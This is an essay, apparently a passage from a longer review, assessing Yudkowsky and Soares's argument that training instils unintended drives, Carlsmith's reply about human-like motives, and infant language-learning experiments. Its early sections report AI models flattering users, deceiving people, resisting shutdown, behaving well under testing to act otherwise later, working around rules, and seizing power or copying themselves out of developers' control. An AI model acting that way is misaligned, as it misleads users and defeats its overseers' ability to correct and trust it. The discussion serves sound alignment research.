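Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives an AI drives, but probably not the ones its developers wanted. They argue this in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and expand on it in the book's online supplement.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one part of the supplement, starts with the example of squirrels. They had to survive winters long before any of them could understand winter and plan to store nuts for it, so natural selection favored those that simply felt like hiding nuts. The instinct works well enough, even though squirrels in some studies failed to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hid. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, but ignore visible leaks that they can't hear. The human taste for sugar once led people to nutritious food, and now often leads them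 to harmful food.

Yudkowsky and Soares think training works in much the same way. It strengthens whatever most easily improves the score, which may not be what the developers intended. In their example, training often rewarded models for flattering users, and the models seem to have developed something like an urge to flatter, which can be dangerous when a user is losing touch with reality. An answer that helps a user and one that only gets her to say it helped will often get the same rating, so a model can't learn the difference from ratings alone.

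Flattery is good evidence that models can learn a substitute for what developers want. But the substitute isn't very strange, since plenty of people flatter those who can reward them. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that theory had predicted this problem for decades. Flattery is therefore weaker evidence for their claim that an AI's drives will be alien and hard to foresee.

They accept that training on human text makes a model more likely to care about human concepts, but write in another part of the supplement that "this doesn't help much". Monkeys at typewriters are far more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but they still won't produce it. They think a model is similarly unlikely to end up caring about people in exactly the right way. But in making this comparison, they assume much of what they need to show. A language model, unlike a monkey typing at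 random, has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and the disagreement is about how much that improves the odds.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that raising an AI like a child would work, because lessons in kindness depend on what a child's brain already contains. They guess that human kindness began partly as a side effect of our ancestors' need to predict each other. Each could use her own brain as a rough model of someone else's, which may be why we wince when somebody drops a rock on his toe. A language model has no human brain to use in this way. Children's care for their parents also has a particular evolutionary history, and is rare even among animals whose parents care for them. Byrnes relies on similar facts, but he hopes that programmers can learn to supply what is missing, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce something else instead. Even if an AI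 did acquire a little kindness, they think the AI might remove it when it later reflected on its goals and changed itself.

The comparison with squirrels has an important weakness. A pretrained model already has a concept of helpfulness before anyone rewards it for being helpful, whereas squirrels couldn't want to survive the winter because they had no concept of winter. Some critics think animal breeding is a better comparison, because breeders can watch for the traits they want and adjust their choices as they go. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates the argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* but finds it less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

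The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), sums up the main premise of this view as the claim that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new situations from how it evolved or was trained. This makes the argument hard to test, because it doesn't predict any particular drive. Almost any odd behavior seems to fit it, and so does good behavior in familiar situations.

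The view predicts that a model's behavior will move further from what its developers intended as the model becomes more capable and gains options it never had in training. If developers trained a model not to flatter, and it stayed honest in very different situations without developing some other odd habit, that would be evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. They could reply that only a superintelligence would provide the real test. That may be true, but until one exists, their confidence about what it would want depends heavily on the comparison with evolution.

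## The view that differences in learning do not decide how values generalize

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training leaves a model with a tangle of strange drives that merely happen to produce good behavior in training. Even if they are right, it would take a further argument to show that the model will do something terrible. Carlsmith's November 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* is mostly about that missing step. He finds it quite plausible that models have strange motives, but thinks such models could still be safe enough to use.

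The essay matters for the comparison with children, though it isn't about them. If a model can be safe without having values like a person's, then showing that it learns differently from a child isn't enough to prove that it's dangerous. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, uses "human-like" in a narrow sense. A motive is human-like if it's built from human concepts, even if no person has ever had it. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have a human-like motive, as long as its concept of a paperclip matched ours.

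### Concepts that come early

A pretrained model already has concepts like honesty before developers reward it for anything. This is Carlsmith's first reason for hope, and it weakens the comparison with squirrels. For this argument, it matters little whether a concept came from web pages or from conversations at dinner. Carlsmith accepts that a model could have the concept of honesty without valuing honesty, like a genie who knows what you want but doesn't care. He claims only that a concept is more likely to shape the model's motives if the model has it early.

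Carlsmith therefore gives a lot of weight to behavior. Fairly simple training has produced assistants that behave decently, including in many situations that their training didn't cover. He complains that people who worry about AI often count the failures and ignore the successes. They treated the strange and hostile messages that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent users in 2023 as evidence that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the rarity of such episodes since then as evidence that it's easier than they thought.

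One reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic and hadn't learned much from the bad cases either. An AI that cared only about reward would behave well while people could control it, so its good behavior now would be little evidence of what it would do later. The reply is fair, but it again leaves their pessimism based almost entirely on theory.

Carlsmith also said that when models deceived people or resisted being shut down, they mostly seemed to be trying to finish a task, be helpful or survive, which are motives a person can understand. As of late 2025, he hadn't seen a model plot against people in pursuit of a world that no human would value. He added that this could change quickly, and that some of what models wrote in their reasoning while scheming in tests struck him as creepy and alien.

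### Judging the whole system

A person's honesty comes from many neurons and habits, none of which is honest by itself. Carlsmith similarly argues that we need to look at whether a model's overall behavior departs from what a person would do in ways that lead to catastrophe. It isn't enough to show that the behavior comes from a messy collection of internal mechanisms, or that these work differently from ours.

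This resembles the claim that children and models reach the same result in different ways, but it is weaker. It requires only that the model's behavior be good enough in the situations the model meets, not that it match a person's everywhere.

Carlsmith illustrates this with two imaginary AIs. One values honesty, and the other values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior throughout training. The second AI will act differently from the first in some cases, but perhaps not in any case where lying would help it seize power. Similarly, two people, Bob and Sally, may disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be dishonest, yet agree about nearly everything that comes up in daily life. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, the small difference between them isn't a strong reason to distrust Bob.

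### Long-term aims and safe instruction-following

How much error people can tolerate depends on what they want the AI to do. Yudkowsky calls an AI a "sovereign" if its values are so good that people could let it pursue its own long-term aims without being able to correct it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but still accepts correction. Carlsmith mostly has in mind an AI that follows instructions safely, which includes not resisting shutdown or retraining.

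Carlsmith accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right. A very capable AI can consider far more possibilities than anyone thought of during training, and two standards that rank ordinary possibilities alike may rank extreme ones very differently. Suppose an AI tries to maximize how happy people say they are. In ordinary cities, people who say they're happier usually have better lives. But of all the cities a superintelligence could build, the one with the highest reported happiness might be one where people are afraid to say they're unhappy.

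He doesn't think anyone should try to build a sovereign. Even one with perfect values would probably take control of the world, since it could do more good that way. He wants AIs that refuse certain acts, such as deceiving their developers or copying themselves to computers outside their developers' control. An honest person refuses to lie now even if she foresees that refusing will lead her to tell five lies later, because she isn't trying to minimize the number of lies. Similarly, an instruction-following AI would reject any option that doesn't follow its instructions.

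Refusals like these can tolerate more error because many slightly different rules rule out the same dangerous acts. For example, people don't need a perfect definition of honesty to see that an AI shouldn't lie to its developers about its plans.

An AI that follows instructions may still have some long-term aims, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that one open-ended drive among many would be enough to make it want more power. Carlsmith replies that such a drive would give the AI a reason to seize power, but other motives could outweigh it. The AI might be strongly averse to the methods required, afraid of failing, or fairly satisfied with what it could get by behaving well. A single ambitious drive would be enough only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI. That could be true of a superintelligence, so his reply is strongest for less capable systems. He cares most about those systems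 because he hopes they can help researchers make later ones safe.

### Image classifiers that make strange mistakes

Carlsmith compares two tasks. In the first, an AI identifies which pictures in a set contain cats and chooses one. In the second, it identifies which possible actions fit a common-sense reading of its instructions and chooses one. Image classifiers do the first task well, even with pictures quite unlike those in their training. They also make mistakes that no person would, because tiny changes to a picture can fool them completely. Carlsmith argues that if a classifier can be reliable enough to use without seeing as we do, a model might follow instructions reliably without having motives like ours.

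Research on vision supports the first half of this comparison. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and images with added noise. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. To find out whether people and models missed the same pictures, the researchers used a measure called error consistency:

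E = (o − c) / (1 − c)

Here o is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong, and c is the share expected by chance from their accuracy alone. If a person and a model are each right 95% of the time, c is 0.905. If they miss exactly the same pictures, E is 1. If they never miss the same picture, both are still right on 90% of the pictures, but E is about −0.05. By this measure, people and models made substantially different errors, while even quite different models tended to make the same errors as each other.

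The difference has lasted even as models have become more accurate. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) used the same human data but grouped the altered pictures by how hard people found them. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, but people's errors still matched other people's more closely than any model's did. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found on three benchmarks that models have stopped becoming more like primate vision as they reach or pass human accuracy, and in some cases have become less like it.

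Making a model's representations more like people's can still improve its performance. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate people's judgments of which of three pictures is the odd one out, then used it to fine-tune other vision models. One of these had represented lizards much like plants and fruits with similar colors or textures, but after fine-tuning it grouped them with other animals. When the models had to learn each category from a single example, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that models tend to get wrong.

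The benefit to a model doesn't seem to grow steadily as it becomes more like people. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) reports that models very like or very unlike people learned better from a few examples than models in between. But the human-like models did better on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, which is closer to what matters for safety.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) looked for the same effect with values in a small experiment, reported in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They had people rate how moral 50 briefly described actions were, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. A simple learning program chose among 25 of the actions and received a reward based on the ratings. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback. The program relied on a language model's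 judgments of which actions were similar, and they repeated the test with many different language models. The closer these judgments were to people's, the fewer immoral actions the program chose, both during learning and afterwards. Results were similar for honesty and fairness.

This is a toy version of the problem, because the program could only choose from a list and had no aims besides the reward. It shows how similarity can help a learner extend people's approval to new cases, though not how much similarity is necessary. This is a reason to expect honesty to generalize better than schmonesty.

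Carlsmith also acknowledges limits to the comparison with classifiers. An AI that could destroy the world needs to be far more reliable than a classifier, which is still useful if it misses one cat in a thousand. An AI might also behave well during testing so that it can do something else later, which a classifier has no reason to do. Carlsmith sets this kind of deception aside when he makes the comparison, but he is very worried about it and thinks strange motives are one way it could arise.

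### Permitted routes to bad ends

An AI with a goal looks for ways to achieve it, unlike a classifier. Carlsmith expects companies to want AIs that can, for example, make money over ten years, and any rule against lying will block some profitable plans. The AI has a reason to look for the closest plan that the rule allows, which researchers call the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. It might mislead customers with selected true statements, or build a second AI that is willing to lie. Forbidding more acts may only lead the AI to look for other plans that are still allowed.

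Giving the rule more weight doesn't fully solve this. The AI will break the rule when the stakes are high if it has too little weight, but with too much, the AI may avoid anything resembling a lie so strictly that it's no longer useful.

This is a serious problem for Carlsmith's proposal, but it isn't clearly an argument for making AI more like us. As he points out, an AI with perfectly human scruples could also search for a way around them, as people with strong principles sometimes do.

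Another reader's objection makes the likeness between people and models matter more. The reader argued, much as Byrnes does about approval reward, that people keep to their principles largely because they want to see themselves as good. An AI that developers reward mainly for results might learn its rules only superficially, and its planning would then work around them. If that's right, models lack what makes refusals reliable in people. Carlsmith's proposal depends on reliable refusals, so it would matter a great deal whether developers could make them reliable in some other way.

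Yudkowsky and Soares write in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* that training for corrigibility would produce only "brittle proxies" for it. Carlsmith answers that nobody has given a rigorous argument that small differences in an AI's rules would lead to a catastrophic grab for power. Such an argument would also have to explain why present models generalize as well as they do. He wants researchers to train models on some kinds of choices and test them on others, and developers to limit the harmful options an AI has. He also wants developers to avoid making an AI smarter while they are giving it new powers, so that they can test the same system they are about to trust. These precautions are sensible, but a company in a hurry might not take them.

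### How much likeness is enough

Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make an AI harder to predict in new situations. If we knew that a classifier recognized cats exactly as people do, we could be more confident about how it would label pictures nobody had tested it on. Similarly, we could be more confident that an AI would be honest in new situations if we knew its honesty worked as a person's does. This similarity to people matters more where testing is difficult, because testing can also give us confidence.

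In January 2026, Carlsmith added that likeness matters much more when a case is both subtle and important. His main example is manipulation. It's easy to tell that an AI shouldn't kill people, but much harder to say when persuasion becomes manipulation, especially if the AI is far better at persuasion than any human. An AI with a slightly different concept of manipulation could do lasting damage while staying within its own rules, and people might not notice. They will probably rely on such AIs for advice before anyone has solved the problem.

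He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep a superintelligence safe, and hopes that earlier AIs will help researchers find an alternative. These concessions imply that likeness sometimes matters. On his view, how much likeness an AI needs depends on how capable it is, what it has the power to do and how well people can test it. A difference between how infants and models learn therefore matters for safety when it changes what a model would refuse to do in situations it will actually face.

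## Whether infants and language models pick up the same patterns

All three views of the analogy make assumptions about how similar infant learning is to pretraining. Experiments with made-up languages are a good way to test those assumptions, because the researchers know exactly what the learner heard and can work out which patterns were there to learn. Aslin and Saffran recall that they borrowed the term "statistical learning" from the title of a 1996 book on computational linguistics, so the comparison between infants and language software dates from the start of the field.

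### Two minutes of nonsense speech

People rarely pause between words, so a baby who hears "pretty baby" has no obvious way to tell that "pretty" is a word and "tyba" isn't. One clue is the transitional probability, the chance that one syllable follows another:

P(Y | X) = (how often the pair XY occurs) / (how often X occurs)

After "pre", the syllable "ty" is fairly likely. Almost any syllable can follow "ty", because people call many different things pretty. A drop in transitional probability therefore suggests that a word has ended.

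Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether babies can use this clue when they have no other. They invented four words, including "golabu" and "bidaku", and had a speech synthesizer say each one 45 times in random order, but never the same word twice in a row. The babies heard two minutes of syllables ("bidakupadotigolabubidaku...") in a flat female voice, without pauses or stress. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same next one, so the transitional probability was 1. Any of the other three words could come next, so the probability between words was 1/3.

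Twenty-four eight-month-olds heard the stream. Each baby then sat on a parent's lap while a loudspeaker repeated a three-syllable string for as long as the baby looked toward a blinking light, up to 15 seconds. The parent and the observer wore headphones playing music so they couldn't influence the result. Half the trials used words from the stream, and the other half used non-words, which had the same syllables in orders that had never occurred. The babies listened to the words for 7.97 seconds on average and to the non-words for 8.85 seconds. The words for half the babies were non-words for the other half, so a preference for the sound of certain strings can't explain the difference.

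A second experiment, with 24 other babies, was harder because it replaced the non-words with "part-words" such as "pigola", which the babies had heard whenever "golatu" came after "daropi". They listened to the words for 6.77 seconds and to the part-words for 7.60 seconds.

The babies might just have recognized the strings they had heard more often. Each word occurred 45 times, but each part-word occurred only about 15 times, because a given word came next only a third of the time. In 1998 the same three researchers removed this difference in *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*. They made two of the four words twice as common as the others, so that a part-word formed where the two common words met occurred as often as a rare word. The babies still told the rare words from these part-words, when the transitional probability was 1 inside a rare word and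 1/2 at the join in a part-word.

In a commentary on the 1996 experiments by Saffran and colleagues, Bates and Elman wrote that the researchers "have proven that babies can learn". This needed proving because many theorists had considered infants poor learners and concluded that much of language must be inborn. Saffran and colleagues more cautiously suggested that some of early development might depend on "innately biased statistical learning mechanisms rather than innate knowledge", which would make the inborn part an inductive bias.

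### What a perfect predictor would do

The stream is simple enough that we can calculate how well any learner could predict it. If a syllable had probability p of coming next, its surprise, measured in bits, is −log₂ p. A syllable that was certain to come has a surprise of 0, and one that had a one-in-three chance has a surprise of log₂ 3, or about 1.58. One syllable in three starts a new word, so the average surprise of a perfect predictor is

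(0 + 0 + 1.58) / 3 ≈ 0.53 bits per syllable

A learner who knew only that the twelve syllables were equally common would average log₂ 12, or about 3.58, bits per syllable. Learning the four words reduces this average by about 85%.

Pretraining a language model works toward the same goal, because it raises the log probability of the token that came next, which is surprise with the sign reversed. A small language model trained on the babies' stream would approach an average surprise of 0.53 bits per syllable, and its surprise would jump at the start of every word, without it being told that there were words. Both learners can therefore find the same regularity from exposure alone.

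But the babies' listening times don't show that they were predicting anything. Aslin and Saffran acknowledge that infants can also use the frequency of syllable pairs. A baby might instead remember chunks that recur and forget the rest, without tracking any probabilities. Babies could also work backward from each syllable to the one before it. In this stream, "da" always comes after "bi", while the first syllable of a word could have come after any of three syllables. The backward probabilities therefore mark the same boundaries as the forward ones. Pelucchi, Hay and Saffran reported in 2009 that eight-month-olds can track backward probabilities, whereas standard pretraining trains language models only to predict forward.

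The listening times also don't follow surprise closely. For a perfect predictor, a part-word contains one mildly surprising step (1.58 bits), and a non-word contains two steps that seemed impossible. Yet the babies listened to part-words only 0.83 seconds longer than to words, and to non-words only 0.88 seconds longer. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different babies and different words, but it doesn't suggest that the much larger surprise made babies listen much longer.

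### How well the finding holds up

Black and Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying Infants' Statistical Word Segmentation*, combined the results of the experiments that followed. They compared effect sizes, the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of the scores. An effect of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The original experiments had effects of about 0.4. In 17 experiments with designs close to the original, the average was 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.40. Across all 68 results, from 1,454 infants, the average was 0.09, which they couldn't reliably distinguish from zero.

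The average for the wider set is hard to interpret. In 16 of the samples, researchers had added another cue, such as stress, that pointed to different word boundaries. Black and Bergmann also counted a preference for new strings as positive and a preference for familiar ones as negative. Some groups of babies may therefore have learned the words but reacted in opposite ways, which would bring the average close to zero. The results did vary far more than chance would explain.

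Much of the difference had to do with whether the voice was synthetic or natural. In the close replications, synthetic speech gave an effect of 0.32, but natural speech gave 0.02. The wider set showed the same pattern, with 0.23 for synthetic speech and −0.05 for natural speech. Black and Bergmann suggest that babies take longer to process a natural voice, so after two minutes some of them still prefer what is familiar. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. It's also awkward that the effect is clearest with synthetic speech, which babies don't normally hear at home.

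Most of these studies tested too few infants to settle the matter. If the true effect were as large as in 1996, a study would need 53 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The typical study tested 22, which gives a 42% chance. If the true effect is 0.21, that chance falls to 16%. Many replications should therefore fail even if the effect is real, and those that succeed will tend to exaggerate its size.

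Black and Bergmann found no clear evidence of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Isbilen and Christiansen's *Statistical Learning of Language* (2022) covered a broader range of studies, including some with older children and adults, and found robust learning but also significant publication bias. Infants probably learn from streams like these, but less reliably than the first experiments suggested. A language model trained long enough on the same stream would learn it almost perfectly every time.

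### Segmenting real speech

The invented words all had three syllables, while parents mostly use short words with babies. In 2004 the linguist Charles Yang tested transitional probabilities on transcripts of real speech to English-learning children. His program put a word boundary between two syllables wherever the probability was lower than for the pairs on either side. Only about 42% of the words it proposed were real words, and it found about 23% of the words in the transcripts.

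The main problem is that the program can never isolate a one-syllable word in the middle of a sentence. To pick out "see" in "do you see the dog", it has to put a boundary on both sides of the word, but two neighboring gaps can't each have a lower probability than the other. In Yang's transcripts, a one-syllable word was followed by another one-syllable word about 85% of the time.

To fix this, Yang gave the program one fact about language, that a word has at most one main stress. More than 70% of the words it proposed were then real, and it found more than 70% of the real words. He took this as a sign that statistics need help from inborn knowledge of language. Others replied that his program's rule for dividing speech is only one way to use transitional probabilities, and that a learner could instead compare different ways of dividing a whole sentence. The 1996 paper had also pointed out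 that real speech contains other cues, which its synthetic stream left out on purpose. A baby who already recognizes "dog" can also use it to tell where the word before it ends and the word after it begins.

*Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (Räsänen, 2026) describes how a learner could link stretches of sound directly to what it sees at the same time, without a separate step for finding words. Harwath and colleagues trained a network to match 111,400 spoken descriptions with photographs. The network's internal activity then tended to be similar for different recordings of the same word, although nobody had marked where the words began.

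Yang's result therefore shows how much the experiments simplified the task, not that statistics are useless to babies. A model trained on text never faces this task, because written English has spaces between words and the text is split into tokens before training. Babies take months to solve the problem, and a model's ability to write well is no evidence about how they do it.

### Whether infants also learn rules

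Elman, who co-wrote the commentary on the 1996 experiments, had already trained small neural networks to predict the next letter or word in a sequence. Räsänen notes that modern language models use the same principle. In 1999 the psychologist Gary Marcus and his colleagues argued that infants could do something that networks like Elman's could not.

*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier experiments with seven-month-olds. The babies heard two minutes of three-syllable "sentences" with the same pattern, either ABB, as in "ga ti ti", or ABA, as in "ga ti ga". They then heard both patterns with new syllables, such as "wo fe fe" and "wo fe wo". They couldn't use transitional probabilities to tell the patterns apart, since they hadn't heard any of these syllables during training. Yet in each experiment, at least 15 of the 16 babies listened longer to the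 unfamiliar pattern. In the first, they listened 40% longer on average. The third compared AAB with ABB, so the babies couldn't succeed just by noticing whether a syllable came twice in a row.

Marcus concluded that infants can learn "algebraic" rules, which contain variables. "The third syllable is the same as the second" is such a rule, because it applies to any syllables. He argued that a simple network like Elman's can't represent variables, so it can't apply what it has learned to sounds outside its training.

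This contrast would matter a good deal for values. "Give back what you borrow" is also a rule with a variable in it, since it applies to anything borrowed, including things not yet invented. If children could learn such rules and networks could not, a network trained on examples of people returning borrowed books and bicycles might not learn that other borrowed things should be returned too.

Other researchers soon published neural networks that reproduced the babies' results, and the two sides never agreed on what this meant. Meanwhile, the experiment became a standard textbook example. Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2018), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, combined 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an average effect of 0.25, much weaker than the original effects of 0.76 to 1.19. The effect was larger with speech, pictures of animals and other things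 that mean something to babies than with tones or geometric shapes. They also examined how the significant results were distributed and concluded that publication bias alone couldn't explain them, so the meta-analysis still looked like decent evidence.

### The ManyBabies replication

In September 2026, a group of 30 laboratories published a much larger test as part of ManyBabies, a collaboration in which laboratories around the world run the same infant experiment. Visser and colleagues had registered their methods and analysis in advance, and a journal had agreed to publish the study whatever the results. The laboratories tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old and included 650 in the main analysis. The babies came from 16 countries, and their families spoke 33 different main languages.

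The babies heard 16 "sentences" with an ABA or ABB pattern, three times each, and then had up to twelve test trials with new syllables. The researchers used a natural male voice, chose sounds that babies from many language backgrounds could tell apart, and evened out the pitch, loudness and length of the syllables.

They found no difference in average looking time. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about 3% in either direction. Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect, and chance alone would produce one or two. The result didn't depend on the babies' age, how many languages they heard or how the laboratory measured their looking.

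Visser and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 30 in favor of no effect, which means the data were about 30 times as probable if the pattern made no difference as if it did. This is less convincing than the narrow confidence interval, because a Bayes factor depends on which effect sizes the analysis treats as plausible beforehand. Theirs gave equal weight to effects of every size, including absurdly large ones, which makes the no-effect hypothesis look better by comparison.

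The new syllables might have been harder to learn from than the old ones, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a separate study in the Netherlands used Marcus's own recordings with 96 seven-month-olds and didn't find the effect either. Too little exposure is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. One laboratory in the ManyBabies study played the training sentences for four minutes by mistake, and its babies also showed no sign of learning the rule. Visser and colleagues accept, however, that some unknown feature of their design may have interfered.

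Opposite preferences may have canceled out in the word experiments, but that seems unlikely in this study, because they would have had to balance almost exactly among babies of every age. On the usual account, older babies should switch to preferring the new pattern sooner than younger ones, yet the study found no effect of age. The laboratories' results also varied no more than chance would predict.

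A baby could also learn a pattern without looking longer when it changes. Looking times did fall as the babies got bored, from about seven and a half seconds on the first trial to about five on the last. But a baby who noticed that "wo fe wo" broke the pattern might not have found this interesting. Two follow-up projects are using pupil size and brain activity to look for signs of learning that looking times might miss.

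The study therefore gives good reason to stop citing this task as evidence that seven-month-olds learn abstract rules. It doesn't show that they can't learn such rules in other ways. It is even weaker evidence about older children, who plainly follow rules with variables, for example when a game requires them to repeat the last word someone said.

Marcus's claim about neural networks has also become weaker. His argument was about simple networks of the 1990s, and today's language models can easily continue an ABB pattern with new syllables. They may or may not do this with anything like Marcus's variables, but his experiment no longer supports the claim that children learn rules while neural networks only learn statistics.

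### Models that learn from sound

Speech models allow a closer comparison because they learn from sound, as babies do. Räsänen's chapter reviews models that learn without any built-in knowledge of language. Many of them are self-supervised, meaning that the training signal comes from the recordings themselves rather than from human labels.

One method, contrastive predictive coding, first turns each short slice of sound into a set of numbers. The model then uses the slices so far to pick the true next one from among decoys taken from other moments in the recordings. It doesn't need to predict every detail of the sound, so it can ignore a cough or a passing car if these don't help it choose. Speech sounds do help, so the model learns to represent them.

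Lavechin and colleagues (2025), whose work Räsänen describes, used this method to build a simulated infant called STELA. They trained it on between 50 and 3,200 hours of English or French audiobooks, to match what a child might hear by the age of three. To test whether it could tell speech sounds apart, they played it "bat", "bit" and a second recording of "bat". It passed if it represented the two recordings of "bat" more similarly than "bat" and "bit". It passed 75% of the time after 50 hours of training and over 81% after 3,200.

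Like babies, STELA was better at telling apart the sounds of the language it had heard. But it also kept getting better at telling apart the sounds of the other language, whereas babies tend to get worse at this for many foreign sounds during their first year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because researchers usually test babies on pairs of sounds that the babies' own language doesn't distinguish, while STELA's test covered all the foreign pairs.

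STELA did less well with words. Lavechin and colleagues gave it pairs such as "camp" and the invented "pamp" and checked which one it assigned a higher probability. After 3,200 hours of speech, it assigned the real word a higher probability almost 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Like children, it did better with words that came up often in the speech it was trained on. But a three-year-old who has heard the same amount of speech knows the meanings of hundreds of words.

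These results are fairly strong evidence that prediction can get a learner started on the sounds of a language, even without inborn knowledge of them. They are weaker evidence about how babies do it, because an audiobook is quite unlike the talk a baby hears at home. STELA's trouble with words could mean that children rely on other things, such as seeing what people are talking about, or just that this particular model isn't a very good learner.

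### Starting broad or starting narrow

Two learners can acquire the same knowledge in different orders. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) studied this with 100 very small transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots.

They invented a language in which every sentence contained four kinds of words in a fixed order, M, N, P and Q, with 40 words of each kind. An extra word at the start or end of each sentence kept the models from relying on position alone. The 40 Q words fell into four groups of ten, and the earlier words in a sentence determined which group the Q word came from. A learner that generalized narrowly would therefore expect only the ten Q words it had seen after a given beginning, while one that generalized more broadly would expect any Q word.

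The models generalized too broadly at first. After 15,000 training steps, one of them ranked all 40 Q words above every other word, but it mixed up the four groups. It even assigned some endings that had never occurred a higher probability than some that had. The models learned the finer distinctions only later. In the model that Wang and colleagues followed most closely, the broad categories were clear by step 24,000, the middle-sized ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

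Some studies suggest that children learn in the opposite order. A child may first learn to use "kick" with the kicker before it and the thing kicked after it, then learn the same about other verbs, and only later combine these into a general pattern for actions. But children also sometimes apply a pattern too widely, as when they say "goed", so they don't always start with narrow patterns.

This is weak evidence about chatbots. Each model had a single layer and represented each word with only four numbers, which may have left little room for anything but broad categories at first. The invented words also had no meanings and were about equally common within each group, unlike the words that children hear. Still, the order could matter if models and children learned values in a similar way. A model that started broad might need more examples to learn the limits of a lesson, while a child who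 started narrow would need them to extend the lesson to new situations.

### Children speed up

Frank's study found that children get faster at learning words, but small language models don't. To show how large the change in children can be, Frank gives the example of a toddler who may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it. A few years later, the same child may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

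The models improved in a much steadier way. Researchers often describe the progress of a language model with a formula called a scaling law:

L = E + B / D^β

Here L is the model's average surprise, D is the amount of training data, and B and β are constants that researchers fit to the results. E is the surprise that no learner could remove, like the 0.53 bits in the babies' stream. L − E is what remains to be learned, and each doubling of the data multiplies it by the same factor, 2^(−β). If β were 0.3, for example, every doubling would remove about 19% of what was left. Frank's small models followed this pattern, while children removed a growing share as they heard more.

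Frank also trained separate models on larger and larger samples, from half a million words to 24 million, to check whether repeated passes through the same text could explain the difference. These models showed no acceleration either. The children's acceleration is partly a result of the method, since some appears whenever a learner gets close to knowing all the words on a list. But that doesn't account for the high rates of acceleration he found in children's learning of individual words.

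Frank offers two kinds of explanation for why children's learning speeds up. One is that their brains mature, so they remember more and process speech faster. The other is that children learn how to learn. A child who hears "the ibex is eating grass" and knows every word except "ibex" can guess that an ibex is an animal. Aslin and Saffran similarly say that finding a few words changes how infants take in the speech that follows. Frank doubts that parents cause the speedup by adjusting their speech to the child's level, because they mostly don't do this very precisely. Giving models easier text first hasn't helped them much either.

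His data don't show which explanation is right, and the answer matters for AI. If children speed up because their brains mature, ordinary pretraining has no obvious equivalent. If they speed up because they learn how to learn, a model might do the same with enough data or a different kind of training. Large models already do something like this within a conversation: if someone explains a new word to a chatbot, it will use the word correctly in its next answer. But this doesn't change the model's weights, and Frank notes that the ability usually appears only after far more training than any child gets.

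This affects how many lessons a learner needs. A mother may have to tell her four-year-old only once that the neighbor's letters are private, because the child already knows a lot about neighbors, secrets and what upsets people. Her one-year-old would learn nothing from the same remark. A large pretrained model also knows a lot before fine-tuning, so it too might need only a few examples. Frank's models were too small, and learned too little, to show whether a few would be enough.

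## Whether grammar can be learned from what children hear

Once children can pick out words, they have to learn how to combine them. By about five, most have worked out the main rules of their language, although adults rarely explain those rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children couldn't do this from what they hear alone, so part of their knowledge must be inborn. Linguists have debated this claim for more than fifty years. Language models have revived the debate because they learn grammar from text without any built-in grammatical rules.

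### The argument and its classic example

The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument starts from the problem that what a child hears is limited and sometimes misleading, so it fits many wrong rules as well as the correct one. Yang and colleagues reach its conclusion in three further steps:

1. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
2. It's hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do this from the same input.
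3. Children must therefore have an inborn bias, specific to language, toward the correct rule.

Critics usually reply that children hear more useful evidence than the argument assumes, or that a general-purpose learner could learn more from it. The argument's conclusion is also stronger than it needs to be, because children might have an inborn tendency to see parts within parts, which would help them with grammar but also with building a tower or planning a game. Lan, Chemla and Katzir left this possibility open in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (2024). They asked only whether a learner would find the rules of human language without a bias toward those rules.

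The classic example is how English speakers form yes/no questions. To turn "The man will leave" into a question, you move the auxiliary, or helping verb, to the front: "Will the man leave?" A child who hears many such questions could infer either of two rules: move the first auxiliary in the sentence, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules work for nearly every question she hears.

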